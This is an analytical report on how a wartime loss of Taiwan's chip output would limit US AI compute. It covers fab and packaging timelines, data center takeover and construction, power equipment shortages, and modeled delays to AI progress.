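Making the wafers takes longer. An advanced chip has around 80 patterned layers, which take roughly 80 to 120 days under a common rule of thumb of a day to a day and a half per layer. TSMC's inventory, probably mostly unfinished wafers, fits that range. It equaled 82 days of production costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call that 张 published in *台积电法说会*. A half-finished phone wafer can't be turned into AI chips, because its lower layers already carry the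 wrong pattern. If packaging, testing and server assembly take another month or two, a switch ordered in January would deliver its first extra accelerators in May or June.

Redirecting TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers to AI would bring a limited gain, because AI already takes most of them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts AI's share of this output at just under 60% in 2026, with the rest going mainly to phones and ordinary processors. If TSMC gave AI all of it, the number of AI wafers would rise to at most 1.7 times the previous level (100 divided by 60). Chiam and colleagues estimate that redirecting a quarter of the phone wafers would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more Google TPUs.

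AI companies are also using up this reserve in peacetime. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of 3-nanometer output in 2027, which would lower the ceiling from 1.7 to about 1.2. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production. If war came in 2027, AI companies would already have outbid most of the customers whose wafers the government wanted to take.

More AI wafers would be useless without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026, measured in bits. But a bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, so the same wafers would yield only about 20–27% more HBM. To match a 67% increase in AI wafers, memory makers would have to stop supplying roughly 60–85% of the consumer market. This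 estimate assumes that they could also expand their HBM stacking lines, which would take time.

Government compulsion might be more useful for memory than for processors. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns manufacturers about as much as HBM, so they no longer have the usual commercial reason to switch to HBM. The US government could give Micron a rated order, but Micron was behind its Korean competitors on the newest HBM, and the US would need South Korea's help to direct SK Hynix and Samsung.

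In March, Chiam and colleagues described the packaging shortage as easing, but in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging was so tight it limited customers' growth, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei's statement is more recent, and TSMC runs most of the packaging lines, so an order to make many more AI wafers would probably have left some of those wafers waiting for packaging.

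### Moving a design to Intel or Samsung

A chip design has a logical part, which specifies what the circuits do, and a physical part, which specifies where every transistor and wire goes. The logical part can move from TSMC to Intel or Samsung almost unchanged, but engineers have to redo most of the physical part because each manufacturer has its own spacing rules and its own library of small ready-made circuits. They also need new versions of the blocks that connect the processor to memory and to other chips, which are among the hardest to get right. Then they need new masks, test wafers and usually at least one round of corrections.

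Wei says that adopting a manufacturer's technology takes about five years, from choosing a process to high-volume production, including the time to build capacity. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Stratechery also says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process.

Some companies have sold versions of the same processor from two manufacturers within months of each other. In December 2021 Qualcomm launched a phone processor made by Samsung, and phones with a slightly faster version made by TSMC were on sale by the middle of 2022. In 2015 Apple sold the same iPhone with processors from both manufacturers, and the two processors had different dimensions because engineers had laid them out separately. These examples show that duplicate designs are possible. But the companies must have started on both versions long before launch, so the short gap between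 products doesn't show that anyone could produce a duplicate in six months after losing a supplier.

A reasonable estimate for moving an accelerator to Intel or Samsung is 16 to 31 months: 6–12 for the physical redesign, 4–5 for masks and first wafers, 3–8 for testing and corrections, and 3–6 to raise output. This assumes that the new manufacturer has a suitable process and spare capacity. AI agents could shorten the redesign, since engineers do most of it in software, but they can't shorten the three or four months a wafer spends in the fab.

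Samsung could most quickly supply chips it already makes or has prepared to make. According to Chiam and colleagues, Tesla is developing its AI5 and AI6 chips for both Samsung and TSMC. Tesla did not design them to train frontier models, but a government short of accelerators might use them for inference and save Nvidia's chips for training. Preparing duplicate designs of the main accelerators in peacetime would shorten the wait by at least a year and cost far less than building a fab.

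### The Arizona record

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the best evidence on how long it takes to build advanced fabs outside Taiwan. TSMC announced the project in May 2020 at $12 billion and says it has since raised the total to $265 billion. The plan includes 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). One of them was making chips in December 2026.

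| | First fab | Second fab | Third fab | First packaging plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction starts | April 2021 | By December 2022 | April 2025 | 2026 |
| Equipment arrives | December 2022 | Late 2026 | September 2027 (planned) | |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (planned) | By 2028 (reported) |
| Construction to output | About 3½ years | About 4¾ years | About 5 years | About 2 years |

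Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives the equipment dates for the second and third fabs, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives the packaging date. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

In December 2022, TSMC (2022) planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026. It later delayed this to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). So TSMC can save several months when it has a strong reason to hurry. But it finished the building in 2025, about two years before it expects volume production to begin. Most of the remaining work is installing machines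 and getting them to produce working chips consistently.

Arizona also gets each new process years after Taiwan. TSMC began making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Phoenix. The working Phoenix fab uses a 4-nanometer process, which suits Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators but not the newer Rubin. If Taiwan's fabs stopped early in 2027, American developers could get more Blackwell chips from Arizona but would have to wait for Rubin.

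More encouragingly, TSMC's yield in Arizona (the share of chips on a wafer that work) is comparable to its yield in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has shown that it can transfer a process to the United States, at least while its engineers in Taiwan are available to help.

### Building in Taiwan and Japan

TSMC appears to build fabs much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That would be 15 to 20 months after the announcement, compared with three and a half years from groundbreaking to output for the first Phoenix fab. The comparison overstates Taiwan's advantage if TSMC had already prepared the site. Tainan also has experienced crews and suppliers nearby, and TSMC's engineers already run 3-nanometer lines there.

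Japan is somewhere in between. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto took about 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to production at the end of 2024, but it makes older and simpler chips. The company plans to start 3-nanometer production at its second Japanese fab in 2028. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

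### Which delays a government could remove

Permits are the easiest delay to remove. TSMC began work on its third Phoenix fab within hours of receiving permission, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, so waiting for the permit had probably delayed the start. A wartime government could also relax limits on working hours. Banning less important construction, as the War Production Board did in 1942, would free electricians and pipefitters, many of whom are now building data centers.

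Visas for foreign specialists are less certain to help. In 2023 TSMC blamed delays at its first Phoenix fab on a shortage of workers who could install its equipment, and it brought in specialists from Taiwan over the objections of local unions. The US government could issue these visas in a day, but the specialists might be unable to leave Taiwan during a blockade.

Government money would not help TSMC much, because the company held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026 and planned to invest $60–64 billion that year. Subsidies might matter more for Intel.

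Faster permits, longer hours and priority for materials might together save 6 to 12 months on a new American fab. This rough estimate assumes that the machines arrive when the building is ready.

Emergency orders could not produce experienced staff. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because production engineers need to work closely with its researchers there. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, covering design, masks, production, packaging and testing. Even Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a large American chip plant, may depend on TSMC's staff. Musk and TSMC are discussing a partnership, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory.

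China could also withhold materials. According to the Stimson Center, chip makers need gallium and germanium, which come almost exclusively from Chinese companies, and China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Japan has spent 15 years trying to become less dependent on Chinese rare earths, a separate group of metals, so substitutes for Chinese gallium and germanium might arrive later than replacement fabs.

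### Why ASML limits a crash program

Any crash program would depend on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and ASML was already short of capacity in late 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Its chief executive still expected supply to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

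ASML has sold around 300 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, recently about 50 a year. If half of them are in Taiwan and ASML makes 65 in 2027 and 85 in 2028, replacing the 150 in Taiwan would take its entire output for both years, leaving none for Samsung, Intel or the memory makers. The share in Taiwan is a guess, but even if it were a third, replacement would take well over a year. Each machine would then need months of installation and testing.

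ASML can't expand quickly, because its suppliers are just as specialized. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which must be smooth almost to the width of an atom. In June, Wei said TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips and that toolmakers blamed a lack of components (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later, TSMC's chief financial officer said he foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC, ASML's largest customer, can get enough machines for a planned expansion but not for a sudden doubling.

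If Taiwan were lost, ASML could send machines ordered for Tainan or Hsinchu to Arizona, Texas or South Korea instead. This could help a good deal in the first two years if the receiving fabs had finished cleanrooms. Chiam and colleagues say that a lack of cleanroom space keeps TSMC from adding 3-nanometer capacity now. It would therefore be useful for a government to have empty fab buildings constructed before a war, and these cost much less than equipped fabs.

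### How long a full recovery might take

Estimates of recovery time range from less than two years to about 15 years, largely because they assume different losses. The shortest estimates are realistic only for a single new fab under good conditions. A 20-month recovery would match the Tainan schedule, but that schedule depends on the workers, suppliers and research center that a war would cut off.

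In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's contract chip production. The estimate is too broad because it covers ordinary chips as well as AI processors. It is also too optimistic, because a minimum of three years leaves little time for equipment shortages or poor early yields. Wei's rule gives a similar three to five years, but it applies to TSMC building with its own staff and a process that already works.

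If the rest of TSMC lost access to the company's research in Taiwan, Intel or Samsung might have to develop a comparable process. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that a new generation of process technology now takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring to full output. But Intel and Samsung already have advanced processes they could build on.

The 15-year estimate dates from 2022 and is given without a calculation. In that scenario, world chip production falls to the level of the early 2000s and stays there while other countries rebuild fabs, tool suppliers and a skilled workforce. That fall now looks far too large, since plants in Arizona and South Korea, as well as Intel's, make advanced chips. The difficulty of rebuilding the workforce is a more serious concern. TSMC's yields in Phoenix only partly ease that concern, because the company achieved them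 with help from Taiwan. A recovery that slow would probably require the loss of most of Taiwan's engineers as well as its fabs, or attacks on factories in other countries.

Regaining the pre-war rate of AI accelerator production would most plausibly take about five years. It might take a little under four if many Taiwanese engineers were abroad and duplicate designs were ready.

### What the United States could get without Taiwan

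The Phoenix fab, which is already operating, would be the largest early source of replacement wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 phone wafers on the 3-nanometer process in 2026. AI uses 60% of the wafers on that process and phones use at most the other 40%, so AI must use at least 650,000. Blackwell and other chips on older processes probably bring AI's total to more than a million. If the Phoenix fab can process 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, using all of them for AI would replace less than a quarter of the 2026 total. It would replace an even smaller share of the computing power, because the fab uses an older process. Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026, would lose that supply.

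Those wafers would also need packaging outside Taiwan. Nvidia has used the American company Amkor for some H200 accelerators, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology for some of their chips. Amkor and Intel would need months to qualify other designs and expand.

The estimates below assume that all Taiwanese exports stop in early 2027 and don't resume, that South Korea keeps shipping memory, and that nobody attacks fabs elsewhere. They give the rate at which new AI computing power reaches American buyers, as a percentage of the rate just before the cutoff. They exclude chips already delivered or in transit.

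| Time after the cutoff | Low | Central | High | Main new source in the central case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0% | 3% | 8% | Phoenix wafers packaged by Amkor and Intel |
| 12 months | 2% | 10% | 18% | Most of the first Phoenix fab switched to AI |
| 24 months | 8% | 25% | 45% | Second Phoenix fab and the first transferred designs |
| 48 months | 25% | 65% | 110% | Third Phoenix fab, Japan, Samsung and Intel |

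In the low case, packaging lines take a year longer to expand and few Taiwanese engineers are available. In the high case, companies prepared duplicate designs before the war and ASML sends most of its machines to American and allied fabs. The estimates for 48 months are the least reliable, because they depend on fabs that TSMC has not yet equipped.

Even in the central case, the United States would receive far fewer chips than on the peacetime trend. If chip sales had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, American buyers would have been receiving about six times the pre-war amount after two years. A return to 25% of the pre-war amount would be only about 4% of that. Growth might well have slowed without a war, but it would have had to stop almost completely for the gap to become small.

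## How quickly data centers could be taken over or built

Because so few new chips would arrive after a cutoff, a wartime government that wanted more compute would have to start with the chips already running. It could reassign many of them to new users within one to three months. Most large data centers take well over a year to build, though the fastest on record took about four months, inside an empty factory.

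### What American data centers do now

The United States had about 10 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, if the 72% American share given earlier applies to the 12–16 million running worldwide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, puts the American share at about 75%.

Nobody publishes a breakdown of this compute by use, so the shares below are estimates that assume the American mix matches the world's. The five best-supplied developers had about 44% of the running total. OpenAI used half of its compute for research and development, and the estimates assume that the other four did the same and split the rest evenly between consumers and businesses. Another 12% goes to recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements, based mainly on estimates cited by Epoch AI that these systems used about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Cloud customers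 and smaller developers have the remaining 44%, with an estimated fifth of that going to research and the rest to business.

| Use | Share of US compute | H100-equivalents in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research and development | 30% | 7.5 million |
| Consumer services | 25% | 6 million |
| Business and government | 45% | 11.5 million |

Each share could be off by ten percentage points. The US total of 25 million H100-equivalents for late 2026 is more certain because two methods give similar numbers. The first assumes that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI found for compute capacity, which would take it from 10 million to 26 million. The second starts from the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment. If they have as much compute per gigawatt as the five largest sites, they hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. In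 September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 99 sites hold about half, the world has around 35 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 25 million.

A government would need to deal with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If it ordered those five companies to set aside a fifth of their American chips, the government would get roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

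### How long a transfer takes

The best example of a fast transfer is Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get more than 220,000 GPUs within the month, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that it was using them by June 1. But both companies wanted the deal, and xAI could run its own models on Colossus 2. An owner forced to hand over a data center would first have to move or drop its existing customers.

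Anthropic also already had software for Nvidia chips. A developer that had used only Nvidia chips would probably need months to adapt its software to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so the government would do best to give each user the kind of chips it already uses. The government would also have to choose between taking part of many sites and all of a few. A fifth of every data center would be enough for running models, but a large training run would require clearing entire sites.

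Secret work takes the longest. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The agreements cover two security grades, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). These networks are already running, so a company can add a model fairly quickly, but the chips behind them limit how much the model can be used.

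Turning an ordinary data center into a classified one would require separate networks, approved encryption and cleared technicians. No federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), so few of a site's existing staff might qualify to stay. The report also says that American companies buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and some cooling equipment from China. In a war with China, security officials might want to inspect or replace those parts before classified work began.

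The next table gives estimated times from the date of a binding order, assuming that the owner cooperates and that officials know which chips they want.

| Transfer | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Unclassified work on a model the site already runs | Days to 2 weeks |
| A whole cluster to a developer that knows the chips | 3–8 weeks |
| A whole cluster to a developer that must adapt its software | 2–5 months |
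| Secret work in a converted commercial building | 4–12 months |

A government in a hurry could shorten the last of these by accepting more risk of spying, for example by letting uncleared staff maintain the cooling and power equipment under guard.

### How xAI built Colossus in four months

xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days and doubled it in 92 more, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Satellite images and company statements support the first figure. Epoch AI dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024, and has 100,000 H100s running by September 2, which is 131 days. It dates the doubling to February 2025, five and a half months later, so the 92 days may refer to installing the chips rather than putting them all to work.

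The usual quotes for a project like xAI's Memphis data center were 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. xAI avoided most of that wait by taking over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. Because the building was already there, crews could install power, cooling and computers at the same time. Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

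Power was the harder problem. The factory had a 15-megawatt supply, but the first 100,000 chips and their servers needed about 139 megawatts. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need one. The county issued a permit about a year later, in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable compute fell by about a quarter between July and September 2025, while workers were replacing the cooling equipment and a third substation was not yet connected.

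The chips came quickly because Nvidia treated the project as a priority and Musk could choose among his own companies' orders. CNBC reported in 2024 that he had Nvidia send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to his social network X instead. A government could legally redirect chips in the same way with a rated order. It could also find empty factories easily, but spare turbines would be harder to find because many other developers have since copied xAI's use of them.

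### Sites of a gigawatt

Larger sites take longer, though again xAI was much faster than its competitors. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and the latest capacities come from Epoch AI's November totals. Months are counted from land clearing.

| | Colossus 2, Tennessee | Stargate Abilene, Texas | New Carlisle, Indiana |
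| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing | February 2025 | May 2024 | February 2024 |
| First chips running | October 2025 (8 months) | September 2025 (16 months) | June 2025 (16 months) |
| Power for computing in November 2026 | 1,246 MW (21 months) | 824 MW (29 months) | 1,037 MW (33 months) |

These figures leave out cooling, which typically raises a site's total demand by about 30%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

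xAI sped up Colossus 2 by placing its gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Still, the project slipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Judging by the later records, each got there about four months late. These are among the best-funded construction projects in the world, so it is hard to believe that more money alone would have brought them in on time.

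When Epoch AI can't determine a data center's opening date, it assumes the computers start working 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A government that took over a roofed but empty building would therefore need about five months to start using it, if power and cooling were available.

### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

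Manufacturers of power equipment have more orders than they can fill. A data center needs large transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a usable level, and a site with its own power plant also needs turbines.

Waits for transformers averaged 128 weeks for large units and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to a mid-2025 survey cited by POWER Magazine. By May 2026, the longest waits had reached four years (ESS News, *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend*, 2026). Part of the delay comes from bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal case, which themselves take two years to arrive (Patel, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, 2026).

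Gas turbines take even longer to get. GE Vernova, the main American maker, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By September, new orders faced delivery in 2032, and some data centers were turning to industrial boilers and steam turbines instead (Robb, 2026, *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*). Siemens Energy quoted a shorter wait of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

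How long a grid connection takes depends on the region. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Pennsylvania and several neighboring states, aims to review new power projects in one to two years, and construction starts after that. The American Security Project expects recent federal reforms to do little to shorten such queues over the next one to three years. Texas is faster because its grid has no federal queue. The American Security Project also reports that 60% of the data-center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mostly because of a lack of power.

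Trump's April 2026 findings under the Defense Production Act cover transformers, substations and the equipment for making grid components (Northey and Marshall, 2026, *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*). A broader finding on large energy projects covers engineering, site preparation and permitting, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. Neither article mentions gas turbines by name.

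The findings release money, which helps only after a factory has expanded. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50%, but not until 2030. If federal money brought the same increase to the whole industry by the end of 2028, and the backlog stayed the same, waits would then fall by a third, from four years to about two years and eight months. They would hardly change before then. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the supply of bushings and skilled workers would grow as fast as factory capacity. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm that Northey and Marshall quote, also doubted that paying for engineering and permits would be enough to get large projects built.

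A priority order, which the April findings don't provide, would work much sooner for a few sites. Most of a four-year wait is time in the queue. If a large transformer takes 9 to 15 months to make and deliver after that, a priority order could save its buyer two years or more, though other buyers would wait longer. For turbines, EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60–70 gigawatts, presumably per year. Three sites the size of Colossus 2 would need about five gigawatts including cooling, or 7–8% of that. A government could move three such projects to the front of the queue, but it couldn't do the same for thirty, which would need most of the world's capacity.

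### Local opposition

Many communities don't want data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, has banned future data centers, and that the Stargate site in Michigan faces local opposition. A panel summarized in the Potomac Institute's *The Imperative for a Resilient AI Manufacturing Supply Chain* warned that state moratoriums on construction also make it uncertain where and when companies can build.

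Nothing in the DPA clearly overrides local zoning. American Security Project goes further, saying that federal laws can't replace local land-use approvals or force state utility commissions to meet deadlines. This is a better description of current law than of the limits of federal power, since Congress could probably exempt wartime projects. A pending bill, H.R. 5927, would extend DPA authority to designated AI infrastructure.

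A president can also get around local opposition without a new law. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, and in July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers. In wartime, the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary grid connections. Bans on future construction don't affect existing data centers, so they would matter little in the first year of a war and more later, when builders ran out of approved sites.

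### When the war needs the same things

A government at war might also make data centers wait for equipment its military needs. For example, Cleanview lists an order for up to 29 of GE Vernova's LM2500XPRESS natural-gas turbine units at Abilene, totaling about 1,000 megawatts. Each of the US Navy's destroyers uses four engines from the same family, so the full order is equivalent to the engines of about seven destroyers.

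Data centers would also compete for copper, which the military needs for ammunition, motors and ships' wiring. A commonly cited figure is 27 tons per megawatt of data-center capacity. At that rate, building 12 gigawatts a year would take about 320,000 tons, roughly a fifth of what American industry uses. Data centers would also compete with new chip fabs for electricians and pipefitters. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a site like Abilene takes a few thousand construction workers.

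Electricity would be more of a local problem than a national one. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks could draw 20.4 gigawatts with cooling, and data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity. At that rate, the sites would use about 3% of average US demand even if all of them were in the United States. But PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, was already 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserves it wanted for 2027–28. If a munitions plant and a data center there competed for power, officials could easily choose the plant, since a training run can pause and resume. Texas, which has more large AI sites than any other state, already requires new large users to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency.

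If chips from Taiwan had stopped, diverting workers and transformers from data centers would do AI little harm, because they would be more useful at a fab in Arizona than at a data center with no chips to install. A government whose chip supply was intact would have to choose between data centers and other uses for them.

### Protecting the sites

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers have made protecting data centers more urgent in the United States. The sites can't be hidden, since Epoch AI can measure their cooling equipment from commercial satellite images. The American Security Project wants the government to name AI data centers as the 17th sector of critical infrastructure and set minimum standards for their physical and cyber security. It estimates that the defenses would cost an extra $2 billion or more by 2030, which is small compared with the $36 billion that Colossus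 2 had cost by June.

Hackers may be a bigger danger to data centers than missiles. They could stop even a perfectly secured data center by disabling the utility that supplies it. A Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon broke into American power, water and communications networks, and US officials said it aimed to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The group spent ten months inside the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

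The report also describes fully duplicated facilities, with a second set of power, cooling and AI hardware ready to take over. This makes sense for banking records, but for AI it would leave half of the chips idle, a large loss during a shortage. Spreading work across sites, with no idle reserve, seems better for everything except the most critical military uses.

How much time protection would add depends on the measure. The estimates below assume that planners include it from the start of construction.

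| Measure | Delay to a new site |
| --- | --- |
| Guards, fences and drone detection | None to 1 month |
| Background checks for staff | None if done during construction |
| Blast-resistant walls | 1–3 months |
| Spare large transformers | None, but 2–4 years until the spares arrive |
| Underground construction | 1 year or more |

Spare transformers might be the best of these, because without them an attacker could shut down a site for years by destroying its substation. But every spare would come from the same queue as the transformers for new data centers.

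### New capacity after 3, 12 and 24 months

The final estimates assume a war that starts in early 2027, with no successful attacks on American data centers. Growing from 10 to 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 took about 12 gigawatts of new capacity at Colossus 2's density of 1.2 million per gigawatt. Because large sites take 15 to 30 months to build, most of what could open in the first year is already under construction, and emergency orders would mainly change which projects finish first. The estimates therefore use 10–16 gigawatts of new capacity in the first year and 10–20 in the second, where the low end applies if the war diverts builders and equipment. They also assume 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, since newer chips do more computation with the same power.

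The case without new chips counts 4–7 million H100-equivalents that had reached American buyers but were not yet running, plus the small flow from Arizona and other sources estimated in the previous section.

| Time after the war starts | New buildings with power and cooling | Compute added if chips keep arriving | Compute added if Taiwan's chips stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2–4 GW | 3–6 million | 3–6 million |
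| 12 months | 10–16 GW | 15–24 million | 4–10 million |
| 24 months | 20–36 GW | 30–54 million | 5–19 million |

A cutoff of chips from Taiwan would make no difference for the first three months, because installers would still be using chips already delivered. By the end of the first year, about two thirds of the new data center capacity would have no chips, based on the middle of these ranges. If the government took half of the compute that now serves consumers and businesses, it would gain almost 9 million H100-equivalents, most of them within three months. A year of construction without new chips from Taiwan would probably add less.

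## Whether war would bring advanced AI sooner or later

A war that stopped chip deliveries from Taiwan would probably delay advanced AI, because it would leave American developers with little more compute than they had at the start. The length of the delay depends on how closely AI progress follows compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models that relationship, and its model can be used to estimate how many months of delay a given loss of chips would cause.

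### From compute growth to AI progress

The model measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability means the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, not that it works alone for two hours.

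Time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If new algorithms need a third of the compute to get the same result, the multiplier is three. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.454%, so ten times as much makes it about 2.8 times as long. In growth rates:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

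Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would make smaller percentage gains each year, so steady progress requires ever more chips. In the long run, the rate of algorithmic progress is therefore a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. One estimate for OpenAI puts that multiple at about 0.95.

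If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, both terms in the equation are proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth then halves the growth of time horizon. During a slowdown that lasts a time T, AI makes only part of the progress it would normally have made, and the missing part is the delay:

delay = T × (1 − wartime growth rate ÷ normal growth rate)

The rates are logarithms of the growth factors because compute grows by multiplication. Suppose the compute stock would triple in a year of peace, so that 200 new chips arrive for every 100 already installed. If a war cuts those additions by 90%, only 20 arrive, and the stock grows by a factor of 1.2. Dividing log 1.2 by log 3 gives 0.17, so AI progresses at about 17% of its normal rate, and one year of war delays it by about ten months.

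Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation within groups, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers used the compute. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that pattern is real, each further step needs more compute than the last, and a slowdown causes a longer delay than the formula implies.

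The formula gives the eventual delay, and the delay at the end of the first year would be smaller. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time that algorithmic progress takes to adjust to a change in compute growth. That is reasonable while compute grows fast, but in a war compute would hardly grow, and the adjustment would take years. Solving their equations for the example above gives a first-year rate of algorithmic progress that is 72–83% of normal, because researchers would keep experimenting on the chips they have. AI would be six or seven months behind by the end of that year. The other three or four months of delay would appear later, because researchers would have fewer chips than in peacetime even after deliveries resumed. This estimate assumes that doubling experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

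Adding human researchers to the model also shortens the delay slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold each year, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked example, a year of war would then cause a delay of about eight months instead of ten. A war that took researchers away from the laboratories would cancel that benefit.

### Delays from a blockade, a long war and a war that spares Taiwan

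The next estimates start from the 25 million H100-equivalents running in the United States in late 2026. They assume that this stock would double each year in peacetime, which is about as much growth as planned data centers have room for in 2027. They also assume that no installed chips fail or are attacked, and that developers keep their present share of the total.

| Event | American stock afterwards | Delay |
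| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-month blockade, with exports back after six months | | about 5 months |
| One year without Taiwan's chips | 29–35 million | 6–9 months |
| Two years without Taiwan's chips | 30–44 million | 14–21 months |
| Taiwan's fabs lost, four years on | 36–67 million | 2½–3½ years |
| One-year war that spares Taiwan | 40–49 million | 0–4 months |

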